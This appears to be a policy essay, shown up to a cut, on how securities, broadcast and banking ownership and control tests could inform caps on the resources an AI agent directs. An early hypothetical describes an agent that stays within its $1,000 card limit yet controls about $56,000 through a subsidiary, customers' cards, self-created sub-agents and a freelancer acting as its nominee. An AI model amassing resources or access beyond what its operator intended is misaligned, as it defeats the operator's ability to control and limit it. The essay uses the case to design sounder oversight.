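# Legal tests of ownership and control as models for limiting what AI agents hold and influence

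## What ownership and control tests measure, and why a cap on an AI agent would need one

Ownership and control tests are legal rules for working out how much of something a person really holds or directs when other people, contracts or companies are in between. Congress wrote several of the American tests in the 1930s, after investors had learned to run large businesses through intermediaries. Such tests now apply to shareholders in listed companies, owners of banks and television stations, foreign investors and the people behind shell companies.

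A similar counting problem arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps with little human direction, for example by spending money or signing up for services. An agent's operator, the person or company that runs it and can change or stop it, may want to cap the resources the agent commands, and so may a regulator. Either would need a rule for what counts towards the cap.

### A limit on one card

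Operators currently set limits on the means of payment. *Issuing for agents*, a developer guide from the payments company Stripe, describes how a business can give each agent its own virtual card and limit how much it can spend, per purchase or over a period, and at which kinds of merchant. The sample code sets limits of $1,000 a month and $100 a purchase. The business can also set a limit per cardholder, covering several cards at once, and can loosen or remove it later. Other providers attach the limit to a digital wallet. Circle's *Custom policies* gives a default limit of 100 USDC a month (USDC is a digital token worth about a dollar). *x402 agent spending controls*, from Fireblocks, which stores digital assets for businesses, calls the balance of a vault "a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend".

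That holds for the vault, but it holds for the agent only if the agent has no other way to spend. Suppose a retailer gives an agent a card with $1,000 a month to restock a shop, and also lets it run a small subsidiary with $40,000 in the bank. Thirty customers authorise the agent to spend up to $500 each on their own cards, using a Stripe service for platforms that lets each customer set the limits. The agent starts four sub-agents with cards of their own; Stripe's guide explains how an agent can create cardholders and cards where the account's permissions allow. It also pays a freelancer to open a cloud-computing account in his name and hand over the password. The statement for the agent's original card never shows more than $1,000 a month, yet the agent can decide how to use $56,000, not counting the sub-agents' cards or the cloud account.

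A monthly limit also lets holdings build up over time, because it restricts only what the agent spends each month. An agent that spends $1,000 a month on stock and sells none of it has $12,000 worth of goods at its disposal after a year, without ever exceeding the limit. None of these examples requires deception, and each limit still bounds the loss from one card, as intended.

### Title, benefit, control and attribution

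Lawyers distinguish several things that people usually just call "owning". Legal title is ownership as a register or an account records it. If a daughter buys and drives a car but the vehicle register shows her father's name, he has legal title. A beneficial owner has power over an asset or gains from it, whoever holds title, though the exact definition varies from law to law. For example, a grandmother may keep a child's birthday money in a savings account under her own name, but the child gets the benefit.

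Control is the power to direct an asset or a company, and a person can have it without owning or benefiting from either. A son with a power of attorney over his mother's bank account can move her savings, though none of the money is his. In *Beneficial ownership definitions*, a brief for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, Knobel argues that company registers should list the holders of such powers, because a person can direct a company without owning any shares.

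Attribution means counting an asset that one party holds as if another party held it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, uses attribution in a rule for its contractors. *How is my ownership or control determined?*, in the eCFR (the online text of federal regulations), adds a spouse's interest to one's own. If a husband and wife each own 15 percent of a family firm, each counts as holding 30 percent, which is more than the 25 percent of votes that the rule treats as ownership or control.

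These distinctions arose because people can hold title or power in name only. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026), a survey by a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, cites a 1933 Senate bill that defined a "dummy" as a person who holds title but has a moral or legal duty to recognise someone else as the owner, or who has nominal power to act but must follow another's direction. Lawyers today would usually call the first sort a nominee. The freelancer with the cloud account fits the description well.

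An AI agent holds legal title to almost nothing. The card it uses is in a cardholder's name and the bank account is in the subsidiary's, though it is harder to say whose name belongs in the register when an agent runs a whole company. The gain goes to the operator or the customers. So a cap on the agent would have to count what it controls, using attribution to combine everything it directs into one total.

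### What happens when a holding crosses the line

The same ownership percentage can have different consequences under different rules. A shareholder who passes a disclosure threshold, such as 5 percent of a listed company in the United States, must report the holding but may keep buying. A cap forbids holding more, though some caps can be exceeded with permission. For example, foreign entities may not hold more than 25 percent of an American company that controls a broadcast license unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allows it, according to *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

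A trigger for supervision permits the holding but puts the holder under a regulator. Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, a company with 10 percent of a power company's votes became a "holding company", and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised its dealings with the power company unless the SEC declared otherwise. Indiana also permits the holding, but an investor who crosses 20 percent of a public company cannot vote the new shares until the other shareholders agree.

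A cap on an agent's resources requires a more accurate count than a reporting threshold does. If an operator only has to report when the resources pass some level, an overcount leads to an unnecessary report. Under a cap, the same overcount blocks a legitimate payment, and an undercount lets the agent exceed the cap.

### Three kinds of control test

Some laws use a fixed percentage. Federal tax law, for example, lets a group of companies file a single return only where the ownership links reach 80 percent of votes and value. Such tests are very predictable, because an investor can work out the answer before buying and an official can check it against the share register. But they can miss people who have control. A holder of 79 percent falls outside the tax rule, and so does someone who runs the company by contract. A percentage test can also cover someone who lacks control. In Knobel's example,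 Paul owns 30 percent of a company and Mary owns 70 percent. Both must register because they pass the usual 25 percent threshold for company registers, even though Mary can always outvote Paul.

A presumption of control is more lenient because certain listed facts lead to a finding of control only if the party fails to disprove it. The Investment Company Act of 1940, which regulates investment funds, presumes that a holder of more than 25 percent of a company's votes controls it and that a holder of 25 percent or less does not. Evidence can overturn either presumption. In 1946 the SEC found that a man with 3 percent had control. He had been the friend and lawyer of the largest shareholder, whose family had dominated the company, and he became president when that shareholder died.

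The burden of proof matters because the holder usually has the documents. Every state has enacted some version of a model insurance law, and most presume control at 10 percent. A holder who denies control must disclose all material relationships with the insurer, so the regulator learns something even when the holder wins. The list of arrangements that raise a presumption is hard to write, because it leaves out any that nobody thought of. The Federal Reserve's rules for banks have perhaps the most elaborate list, which pairs small shareholdings with board seats, business dealings and contract rights.

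Other laws call for a judgment of the whole relationship. Since 1948 the SEC has defined control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". Congress had left the word undefined in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. According to the House report on the 1934 law, it would be hard, if not impossible, to list the ways of exerting control. Under a test like this, someone can control a company while owning a small fraction of its shares. In 1938 a Delaware judge found that Charles Guth controlled the company Loft with about 11 percent of its shares, because he was its president and almost none of its directors would have dared to oppose him.

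When control depends on the facts of each case, nobody knows the answer in advance. In 1966 A. A. Sommer told securities lawyers to expect "no slide rule computation". Disputes over control also tend to need a trial, and worry about the number of shareholder suits led to a stricter line of Delaware decisions. The Delaware legislature took the same stricter approach in a 2025 statute, under which a shareholder without a majority needs at least one-third of the votes to count as controlling. Laster's survey is partly an argument against this approach.

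Many rules combine different kinds of test. The FDIC's rule for contractors has a 25 percent threshold, a list of offices that amount to control, and an opening sentence that makes every case depend on its facts.

For an AI agent, speed further constrains the trade-off. When an agent tries to pay by card, Stripe by default gives the operator's software two seconds to approve or decline before the card's standing rules apply. That is long enough to add up a total, but not to investigate who really directs a subsidiary. A cap that covers more than one account would therefore need somebody to decide beforehand which accounts count toward the agent's total, so that the software only has to add them up when the agent tries to pay.

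### Counting down a chain

Indirect holdings need arithmetic as well as a definition. Take a person who owns 33 percent of a partnership. The partnership owns 60 percent of a company, and the company owns 40 percent of the target. Multiplying the links gives the person's economic share:

0.33 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.0792, or about 7.9 percent.

The FCC uses this multiplication for equity but counts votes differently. Under the FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020), a link of 50 percent or more, or one that carries actual control, counts as 100 percent in the voting calculation. The reasoning is that whoever has 60 percent of a company's votes decides how that company casts all of its own votes in other companies. An earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), has the same wording.

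The FCC calls a limited partner "insulated" if the partnership agreement keeps him out of running the business, and it counts his voting share as equal to his equity share. It treats any other limited partner as holding everything the partnership holds in the next company down the ownership chain.

| Count | Person to partnership | Partnership to company | Company to target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
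| Equity | 33% | 60% | 40% | 7.9% |
| Votes, insulated partner | 33% | 100% | 40% | 13.2% |
| Votes, partner not insulated | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Votes, partner not insulated, and the company has actual control of the target | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four results exceed a 5 percent disclosure threshold. Only the last two exceed a 25 percent cap, and they do so because of a clause in a partnership agreement.

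In the equity count, halving any link halves the result. In the voting count, the result is the same whether the middle link, the partnership's stake, is 50 or 100 percent. But if that stake falls from 50 to 49 percent and the partnership has no actual control, the insulated partner's count drops from 13.2 to about 6.5 percent and the uninsulated partner's from 40 to 19.6 percent. Selling one percentage point cuts each count by about half, which gives the owner a good reason to sell.

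Plain multiplication errs in the other direction, by understating control. If a person owns 51 percent of a company, which owns 51 percent of the next, and so on through five companies, that person can direct all five. But multiplying the stakes gives them only about 3.5 percent of the last one, while the FCC's method of counting voting interests would give them 100 percent.

That count can also overstate a partner's influence, since a partner with a third of a partnership may have little say in it. The FCC's amendments to this group of rules took effect on May 11, 2026 (*Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Updated Foreign Ownership Rules*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *FCC Streamlines Foreign Ownership Rules and Codifies Existing Practices*, the rules still credit limited partners with more votes than they may have, but when an investor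 seeks advance approval for a larger stake, the FCC will not treat a deemed 50 percent as control in itself.

If a person can be treated as owning the same asset in more than one way, a rule must also say which way counts. Under a gift-tax regulation in Tax Notes' *Indirect holding of interests*, it is the one that attributes the largest total ownership to the person.

An agent is linked to its sub-agents by permission to instruct them, usually up to some sum, and not by shares that could be multiplied. Because the agent either has that permission or doesn't, the link resembles the FCC's controlling link more than its equity link, so four sub-agents with $1,000 each would add the full $4,000 to the agent's total. If a human must approve each payment, the link looks more like the insulated partner's. Whoever sets the cap would have to choose whether to count such a link in full, in part or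 not at all, since no percentage determines the answer.

### How far American statutes agree

Laster thinks "control" keeps the same meaning across the laws that matter most to his question, although courts and scholars often say its meaning varies from one law to the next. He surveys statutes that aim to reach the people who actually exercise power and stop them from imposing unfair deals, and he finds that all of them judge control by the influence a person has in fact. Of the thirty states that define control in their securities laws, twenty-five use the SEC's definition. Thirteen states presume control at 10, 20 or 25 percent, and none presumes that control is absent below a set percentage.

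Some of this agreement comes from how he chose the statutes. He sets aside tax law because its 80 percent line protects revenue rather than holding anyone to account, and he gives privacy law little weight for a similar reason. That seems fair, but it means his finding is about laws with a common purpose. Even among those, the levels he reports are scattered.

| Law | Level of votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
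| Trust Indenture Act (1939) | Above 5%, held by a bond trustee in the borrower | Conflict of interest |
| Model insurance holding company law | 10% | Presumption of control |
| Indiana control share law | 20%, one-third, majority | New shares lose their votes until other shareholders agree |
| Investment Company Act (1940) | Above 25% | Presumption of control |
| Rules for small business investment companies | 30%, with a part in management | Control |
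| Delaware (2025) | Below one-third | No control by a minority shareholder |

A cap on an AI agent would have the same purpose as Laster's group, since it would have to cover resources that the agent directs under other names. That is a reason to borrow the functional definition. The percentages are less suitable for an agent. Indiana's legislature chose 20 percent because the other shares in a public company are usually scattered among many holders, so someone with 20 percent can dominate. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means used similar reasoning in 1932 to put the lower limit of working control at about 15 percent. An agent's control over an account doesn't depend on how many other people have an interest in the money, because an agent with the password can empty it.

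## The five percent disclosure rule for shareholders

Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed American company's voting shares must report it publicly under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Congress added the section in the Williams Act of 1968, after bidders had begun to take over companies by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders, who had to decide whether to sell while knowing little about the buyer. Shareholders can now learn about the buyer from the report, but so can the company's managers, who can then start to defend their positions. A buyer who wants more shares has good reason to stay hidden, because disclosure tends to raise the price and increase managers' resistance.

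### Power to vote or to sell

SEC Rule 13d-3, *Determination of beneficial owner* in the eCFR, defines a beneficial owner for this purpose as anyone who can vote or sell a share, or direct someone else to do so. A person may share either power with others or hold it indirectly, and it can come "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise". A beneficial owner must add up all the shares of that class over which they have either power.

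Suppose Anna owns 2 percent of a company in her own name. She is also the trustee of 2 percent for a nephew, and she and her brother jointly decide how a family partnership votes another 2 percent. Anna counts as owning all 6 percent and must report, even though her nephew gets the benefit of the shares held in trust. The partnership's 2 percent also counts in full for her brother, so the holdings of all the beneficial owners can add up to more than 100 percent of a company.

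According to SEC staff (SEC, 2017), a shareholder who lets an investment adviser make every decision about voting and selling is still a beneficial owner if she can take that authority back within 60 days. The shares also count for the adviser, who can vote and sell them. An operator who lets an AI agent run an account, and can withdraw the permission at any time, is in much the same position as the shareholder, so on this approach the money in the account would count for both the operator and the agent.

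Under the five percent rule, marriage alone does not make one spouse the beneficial owner of the other's shares. The SEC's staff look at whether a husband or wife actually has some control over the other's shares, whereas the FDIC's rule for contractors automatically counts a spouse's shares.

The rule also applies regardless of who gains from the shares. An investor who owns 6 percent of a company can borrow and sell the same number of shares, so that he neither gains nor loses when the price changes. He still counts as a 6 percent holder because he can still vote. Someone who sells all her shares shortly before a shareholder meeting, but after the date that fixes who may vote there, remains a beneficial owner until the meeting ends.

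The rule makes exceptions for people who have such powers in the ordinary course of business. A broker who holds customers' shares in his own name is not the beneficial owner of those shares if stock exchange rules stop him from voting on contested matters without instructions. A bank that takes shares as security for a loan generally doesn't count them toward the five percent until the borrower defaults and the bank decides to use its power over them.

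### Shares a person could acquire

A right to acquire shares within 60 days counts as if the person already had them. If a company has 100 million shares and an investor owns 3 million, she has 3 percent. If she also has an option to buy 3 million new shares next month, the calculation is

(3 + 3) ÷ (100 + 3) = 0.058, or 5.8 percent.

The new shares go into the total only when calculating her percentage, so other holders' percentages stay the same. If she bought the option to influence control of the company, the shares count at once, even if she can't use the option for a year.

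But shares don't count while her right to acquire them depends on a condition outside her control, such as the SEC clearing a registration document. Some investors hold securities that convert into shares, on terms that forbid any conversion that would take them above 5 percent. The SEC's staff accept that limit only if it is binding. Among other things, the investor must be unable to waive it, and it must also apply to affiliates and to anyone who takes over the securities.

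That standard is also sensible for an AI agent's spending limits, because an agent that can get its limit raised is not bound by it.

Rule 13d-3 also has an anti-evasion clause. A person still counts as the beneficial owner if they use a trust, a proxy or any other device to avoid that status as part of a plan to escape the reporting duty.

### Schedule 13D, Schedule 13G and the deadlines

The full report, Schedule 13D, covers the buyer's identity, source of money, reasons for buying, and any contracts about the company's shares. Certain financial institutions and other investors with less than 20 percent can use a shorter form, Schedule 13G, but both must certify that they did not buy the shares to change or influence control of the company and that their holding does not have that effect. People who pass 5 percent without buying shares, such as when the company buys back other holders'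 shares, can generally use the short form too.

The SEC (2023) shortened the deadlines in amendments that took effect in February 2024, with the new Schedule 13G dates following that September.

| Report | Earlier deadline | Present deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First Schedule 13D | 10 calendar days after passing 5% | 5 business days |
| Change to a Schedule 13D | "Promptly" | 2 business days |
| First Schedule 13G, passive investor | 10 calendar days after passing 5% | 5 business days |
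| First Schedule 13G, institution | 45 days after the end of the year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |

In five business days, an investor can buy a lot of shares, and an AI agent could acquire and dispose of a holding many times. A report due within that time could show a regulator what the agent had held, but it could not stop a payment.

The duty to file does not depend on intent. In one of the staff's examples, a customer told his broker to buy no more than 4.9 percent of a company and the broker bought more than 5 percent by mistake. The customer refused to pay for the extra shares and ordered the broker to sell them, but he still had to file.

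The choice of form, though, depends heavily on intent. In February 2025 the staff said that an investor may lose the right to use Schedule 13G if he puts pressure on managers, for example by hinting that he will vote against the directors unless they change a policy. He can still tell managers what he thinks and how it may affect his vote. Some larger institutional investors temporarily stopped talking to companies while they worked out what this guidance meant, according to the law firm Cooley's *Corp Fin Issues Three “Section 13G” CFIs Further Clarifying Shareholder Engagement Processes*. In September 2026 the staff added that an investor does not lose the right to use Schedule 13G merely by discussing his votes at a company's request, or by asking the company to explain its filings.

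### When separate holders become a group

Investors could stay under 5 percent by splitting a holding among themselves, so section 13(d) treats people who act together as a single person. Three funds that each own 2 percent of a company have nothing to report, but if they agree to vote for the same directors, they become a group with 6 percent and must file.

The agreement can be unwritten and even implicit. In *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted that circumstantial evidence can show an informal understanding. But the understanding must be about acquiring, holding, voting or selling the shares, so doing other things together is not enough.

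Under the staff's interpretations, the group counts as a new person with 6 percent, and each fund still has only its own 2 percent. If one fund can direct how the others vote, however, that fund has 6 percent by itself. Applied to AI agents, the same rule would count money held by an agent's sub-agents as the agent's own, but would add up the holdings of agents that cooperate as equals only for the group. Copies of one AI model that act alike without any agreement are harder to classify.

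In 2022 the SEC proposed broad changes to these rules, including shorter deadlines and a new definition of a group. The statute covers people who "act as" a group, but the SEC's rule covered people who "agree to act together", and the proposal would have removed the reference to agreement. It would also have listed circumstances in which shareholders could talk to each other and to the company without being treated as a group.

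Investors objected that ordinary conversation might then count as forming a group. Suppose two pension funds discuss a company's pay policy and both vote against it a month later. Without having to prove an agreement, the company's lawyers could argue that the funds had been a group all along and had failed to report. The SEC's list of safe circumstances would protect only the conversations it covered.

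In 2023 the SEC dropped the new definition and issued guidance on the existing law instead. According to the National Law Review, the SEC's view was that the statute already covered concerted action without an express agreement, so it didn't need a new rule. Under the guidance, shareholders who merely exchange views about a company are not a group. But an investor who tells others that he is about to file a Schedule 13D, so that they can buy before the price rises, may have formed a group with them.

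The SEC kept the broad reading and gave investors examples to rely on, so they won less than it might seem. Their fear was probably reasonable. The institutions that went quiet in 2025 were reacting to guidance about which form to file, and being wrongly treated as a group would have had worse consequences for them. The SEC staff have since added a detailed example. Investors who together negotiate the terms for buying new shares from a company are not a group for that reason alone, as long as each decides for itself whether to buy and none takes on duties to the others about the shares.

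### Swaps and the railroad case

Because beneficial ownership depends on power over shares, an investor can have a large financial interest in a company without counting as a beneficial owner. Investors usually do this through a total return swap, a contract that gives them the gains and losses on shares they do not own.

Suppose a fund makes a swap with a bank on 1 million shares priced at $40 each. For a year the fund pays the bank 5 percent interest on $40 million, which is $2 million. If the price rises to $46 and each share pays a $1 dividend, the bank owes the fund $7 million, and the fund is $5 million ahead after interest. If the price falls to $35 instead, the fund loses $6 million after the dividend and the interest. The fund would have had roughly the same results if it had borrowed $40 million and bought the shares.

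The bank does not want to bet against the fund, so it will usually buy 1 million shares itself as a hedge. It then earns on the shares whatever it owes the fund. The bank has title to the shares and can vote them, while the fund has the gains and losses. In a "cash-settled" swap, the fund receives only money at the end and has no right to the shares.

Two hedge funds, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI) and 3G Capital Partners, used swaps of this kind on the railroad company CSX. In 2006 they decided that CSX would be worth more under different policies, and perhaps different managers. They bought shares and entered into cash-settled swaps with several banks. The shares the banks held as hedges far outnumbered those the funds owned outright.

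TCI spread its swaps across several banks so that none would need to buy more than 5 percent of CSX as a hedge. If a fund divides swaps on 12 percent of a company equally among three banks, each bank buys 4 percent. The banks don't have to report, and neither does the fund, because it owns no shares. 3G's shares and swaps together never exceeded 5 percent of CSX, so it could safely use one bank, Morgan Stanley.

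TCI could not be sure how the banks would vote. When a contest for board seats began to look likely, it reduced its swaps and bought more shares. The funds filed a Schedule 13D as a group on December 19, 2007, and the following month they nominated candidates for a minority of the board. CSX sued in March 2008, asking the court to stop the funds from voting at the shareholder meeting that June and to forbid further violations.

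The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, held in June 2008 that TCI had broken the disclosure law. He relied on the anti-evasion clause, finding that TCI had used the swaps to avoid becoming a beneficial owner as part of a plan to escape the reporting duty. The banks' hedging shares therefore counted as TCI's, and he did not decide whether TCI had real power over them. He also found that the two funds had formed a group by February 13, 2007, about ten months before they reported it. He ordered the funds not to break section 13(d) again, for any company, but concluded that the law did not let him stop them from voting the 6.4 percent of CSX they had bought after forming the group.

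The appeals court agreed in September 2008 that the funds' votes should stand, and gave its reasons in 2011. Section 13(d) exists to inform shareholders, and CSX's shareholders had the funds' report about six months before they voted. Cancelling votes at that point would have protected nobody and might have harmed shareholders who knew the facts and chose to support the funds. CSX argued that the law would have no force without this penalty. The judges replied that a law can have force without every possible sanction, and they left open what a court should do if a report comes too late for the vote. The funds' campaign for board seats succeeded, according to McDermott's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* (2011).

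The three judges could not agree about the swaps, so they left that issue undecided and looked only at the shares the funds owned outright, which together passed 5 percent by April 10, 2007. If the funds were already a group by then, their report was due on April 20 and came about eight months late. But Kaplan had not specifically found that the funds had combined to acquire shares, so the judges sent that question back to him and set aside his order against future violations.

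One of the three judges, Ralph Winter, wrote separately that a cash-settled swap does not make its holder a beneficial owner unless the holder and the bank have some understanding about how the bank will vote its hedging shares or what will happen to them. He pointed out that TCI had to end its swaps and buy CSX shares at the market price before it could vote them, so it paid for both the swaps and the shares. He also thought investors needed to know in advance what they had to report, and that they could not learn this from long lawsuits about states of mind.

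Since then the SEC has moved close to Winter's position. In 2022 it proposed treating some holders of cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners, but it dropped that too, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Issues New Beneficial Ownership and Other Guidance* (2026). In July 2026 its staff said that a standard cash-settled swap does not confer beneficial ownership and is not by itself evidence of a scheme to evade disclosure. A fund may count as the beneficial owner of the bank's shares if it uses the swap to tell the bank how to vote them or to arrange in advance to get them. Anyone who must file a Schedule 13D for other reasons now has to list their cash-settled derivatives in it, but an investor with swaps and no shares still does not have to file anything.

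Whether an arrangement counts as a scheme depends on the investor's state of mind. *More on the Recent “Grab Bag of New CFIs”* (Ervine, 2026) explains that the staff look for an intention to create a false appearance. For a swap, this means the person knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the swap would make his interest look purely financial when it was not. This test would be hard to apply to an AI agent unless the law looked at the operator's state of mind instead, but an operator might honestly not know what arrangements the agent had made.

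### Porsche and Volkswagen

A German case from the same year showed that such contracts can matter even if nobody votes the hedging shares. On October 26, 2008, the carmaker Porsche announced that it owned 42.6 percent of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and had cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent. German law had required Porsche to report the shares but not the options, because they gave it no right to receive shares.

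The two positions came to 74.1 percent. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20 percent, so if the banks had fully hedged Porsche's options, less than 6 percent was left for everyone else to trade. Many traders had sold borrowed Volkswagen shares, expecting the price to fall, and now had to buy shares to return to the lenders. The price rose from about €210 to a brief peak above €1,000 within two trading days.

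TCI's swaps had raised the question of who might influence the banks' votes. Porsche's options also reduced the number of shares available to trade, which affected other investors whatever the banks did with their votes. A rule that counts only voting power would not have covered this effect on trading.

Under a change to German law that took effect in February 2012, investors must report holdings of 5 percent or more in instruments that merely make it possible to acquire shares, including instruments that pay only cash. The statute specifically includes contracts where the other side could reduce its risk by holding the shares, as a bank does when it hedges. The duty to report applies without proof of a secret understanding or an intention to mislead.

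The German rule therefore suits an AI agent better in one respect, because an official could apply it by reading the contract. But it also covers funds that want only the financial return and will never seek influence. This overcounting would do more harm under a cap than under a reporting rule.

### Late and missing reports

The SEC periodically charges late filers in batches, as it did in 2014, 2015, 2020 and 2023, according to Free Writings' *SEC Enforcement Sweep Brings Actions for Delinquent Ownership Reports* (2024). In September 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with 23 firms and individuals, and with two companies that had contributed to their insiders' failures to file. The penalties totaled just over $3.8 million, an average of about $155,000. They ranged from $10,000 for one individual to $750,000 for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had also filed other reports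 late. Goldman Sachs paid $300,000. The settlements covered reports by company insiders as well as by 5 percent holders.

These numbers do not give a rate, because the SEC did not say how many filers it had checked. Its staff used data analytics to find people who had reported late. This works well when a holder eventually files a dated report. A holder who never files, or who holds shares through someone else, would be much harder to find this way.

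The SEC's case over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shares involved far larger sums. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026), Musk's wealth manager told a broker in January 2022 to start buying shares for a trust that Musk controlled, but to stay within 5 percent. In March, on Musk's instructions, the manager told the broker to exceed that limit. The trust passed 5 percent on March 14, which made a report due on March 24. Musk and the trust filed on April 4, eleven days late, and disclosed a stake of more than 9 percent. They used the short form for passive investors, then switched to a Schedule 13D the next day, when they also disclosed that Musk had accepted a seat on Twitter's board.

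Twitter's shares rose 27 percent on the day of the first report, from $39.31 to $49.97. Between the missed deadline and that report, the trust had bought about 13.2 million shares for roughly $515 million. At $49.97 each, they would have cost about $660 million, so the delay saved the trust roughly $144 million, assuming an earlier report would have raised the price just as much. The SEC put the saving at $150 million.

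The SEC sued Musk in January 2025 and at first wanted him to give up the $150 million. In May 2026 it dropped that demand, added the trust as a defendant and proposed a settlement. The trust would pay a $1.5 million civil penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC would dismiss the case against Musk personally (SEC, *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003*, 2026). Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on July 8, 2026, despite what she called "significant misgivings" (Gerut, *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*, 2026).

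The SEC told the judge that this was the largest penalty it had ever obtained for a violation of this kind. But it is about 1 percent of the alleged saving, so a buyer who expected the same treatment would still profit from filing late. The judge was also troubled by who would pay. The settlement imposed the penalty and the order against future violations only on Musk's trust. He is its only trustee and only beneficiary and can revoke it at any time, so Rule 13d-3 counts its shares as his own.

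## Control of banks in United States law

An investor who has filed a Schedule 13D can keep buying shares, but a company that gains control of an American bank takes on much heavier duties, because the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 puts such a company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Investors therefore want to know before they buy whether a stake will count as control. Congress and the Federal Reserve have changed the law several times, often because companies had found a lawful way to own a bank without being subject to it.

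### Three routes to control

A company controls a bank if it owns or can vote 25 percent or more of any class of the bank's voting shares, directly or through others. It also has control if it decides the election of a majority of the bank's directors. If a company meets neither test, the Federal Reserve can still find, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. Congress added this third test in 1970 because a company could direct a bank while keeping its stake under 25 percent.

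The Federal Reserve reads "controlling influence" broadly. In a 1977 decision it relied on an older court ruling that a company can have such influence without always getting its way. In 1997 a federal appeals court described the standard as "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". But the Act presumes that a company with less than 5 percent of the votes has no control, so most of the hard cases fall between 5 and 25 percent.

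A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company and takes on continuing legal obligations. It must accept examinations, file regular reports and keep enough capital and liquid assets. It must support the bank financially if the bank gets into trouble, and the law restricts its dealings with the bank. It must also stay out of most business unrelated to banking, because Congress wanted to separate banks from commercial companies. If a supermarket chain bought 30 percent of a bank, it would generally have to give up either the shares or the supermarkets. A bank holding company also needs approval before it goes above 5 percent of another bank's voting shares, according to the text of the Act on govinfo.

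### How the permitted ties shrink

For decades investors had to work out what counted as controlling influence from past decisions, a few presumptions and policy statements. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the process "Delphic and hermetic", according to Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive*. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) replaced much of this with a published scale. The Federal Reserve now presumes control when an investor has a certain percentage of the votes and specified other ties to the bank. The table lists the ties an investor can have at each level of voting power without being presumed to control the bank.

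| Tie to the bank | Under 5% of votes | 5% to under 10% | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | Under half | Under a quarter | Under a quarter | Under a quarter, and not the chair |
| Seats on a committee that can bind the bank | No set limit | No set limit | A quarter or less | A quarter or less |
| Senior officers in common | No set limit | One, but not the chief executive | One, but not the chief executive | None |
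| Business dealings, as a share of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses | No set limit | Under 10% | Under 5%, on market terms | Under 2%, on market terms |
| Contract rights | No contract to manage the bank | None that significantly restrict the bank's managers | None that significantly restrict the bank's managers | None that significantly restrict the bank's managers |
| Total equity, including nonvoting shares | Under one-third | Under one-third | Under one-third | Under one-third |

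The limits on business dealings tighten fastest as an investor's share of the votes grows. A large customer or supplier can pressure a bank by threatening to leave, and its threat carries more weight if it also has many votes. Dealings on unusually good terms count against an investor with 10 percent or more of the votes because they suggest it already has influence.

The rule limits who can chair the board because the chair may set the agenda for its meetings. An investor with 10 percent of the votes is also presumed to have control if it asks other shareholders for their votes to fill a quarter or more of the board.

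Some commenters on the proposal thought these limits too low and warned that, because they also apply when a bank buys shares in another company, they would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups. Others feared that companies would gain more influence over banks without coming under supervision. The Federal Reserve kept most of the proposal, but the final rule measures business dealings only against the revenue and expenses of the company whose shares the investor holds, while the proposal would have measured them against the investor's too. A small software firm that earns half its income from one large bank can therefore own 6 percent of that bank without those dealings creating a presumption of control.

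The Federal Reserve also refused to set different limits for banks with many independent directors. The proportion of independent directors can change without the investor doing anything, so an investor could have exceeded a limit by accident.

### One investor at 9 percent and at 16 percent

Suppose a software company, Larch, owns 9 percent of the voting shares of a bank with twelve directors. Two of the directors represent Larch, and one of those two chairs the board. A Larch manager also serves as the bank's head of technology. The bank pays Larch $12 million a year for software, which is 8 percent of the bank's $150 million in yearly expenses. Larch also owns nonvoting shares, which bring its stake to 20 percent of the bank's total equity. No contract lets Larch block decisions by the bank's managers.

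None of this raises a presumption of control. Larch holds a sixth of the board seats, shares one officer with the bank who is not the chief executive, and accounts for less than 10 percent of the bank's expenses. Because it also has less than 10 percent of the votes, the rule presumes that it does not control the bank.

Larch then buys more voting shares and reaches 16 percent of the votes and 26 percent of the total equity. It can keep its two directors, and its equity is still under one-third. But it is now presumed to control the bank on three separate grounds: its director chairs the board, its manager is a senior officer, and its software sales exceed 2 percent of the bank's expenses. To avoid the presumption, Larch would have to give up the chair, withdraw the manager and cut its sales to the bank by three-quarters, to below $3 million.

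If Larch keeps all three ties, the Federal Reserve can issue a preliminary finding of control. Larch then has 30 days to offer a plan to end the control, apply for approval, or contest the finding and ask for a hearing. The Federal Reserve can also find control where no presumption applies, but says it generally does not expect to.

A sliding scale stops an investor from staying just under a single percentage limit and then adding as many other ties as it likes. A similar scale might suit an AI agent with partial powers over several accounts. The bank limits still change abruptly at each step, so Larch's software contract would have been too large as soon as it reached 10 percent. An investor that already has control gains less by selling a few shares, because the rule generally presumes that a company keeping 15 percent of the votes still controls the bank for two years after it would otherwise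 have lost control.

Several investors can also buy a whole bank without any of them controlling it. Five firms could each buy 20 percent, for example, if they acted independently and kept their other ties within the limits. Mondaq's *FDIC Opens Door To Private Equity Acquisitions Of Failed Banks* describes such "club" deals, which private equity firms used to acquire the failed banks IndyMac and BankUnited after the 2008 financial crisis. Soon afterward, the FDIC issued guidance that discouraged private equity firms from buying failed banks. It withdrew the guidance in March 2026.

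### Single-bank companies and "nonbank banks"

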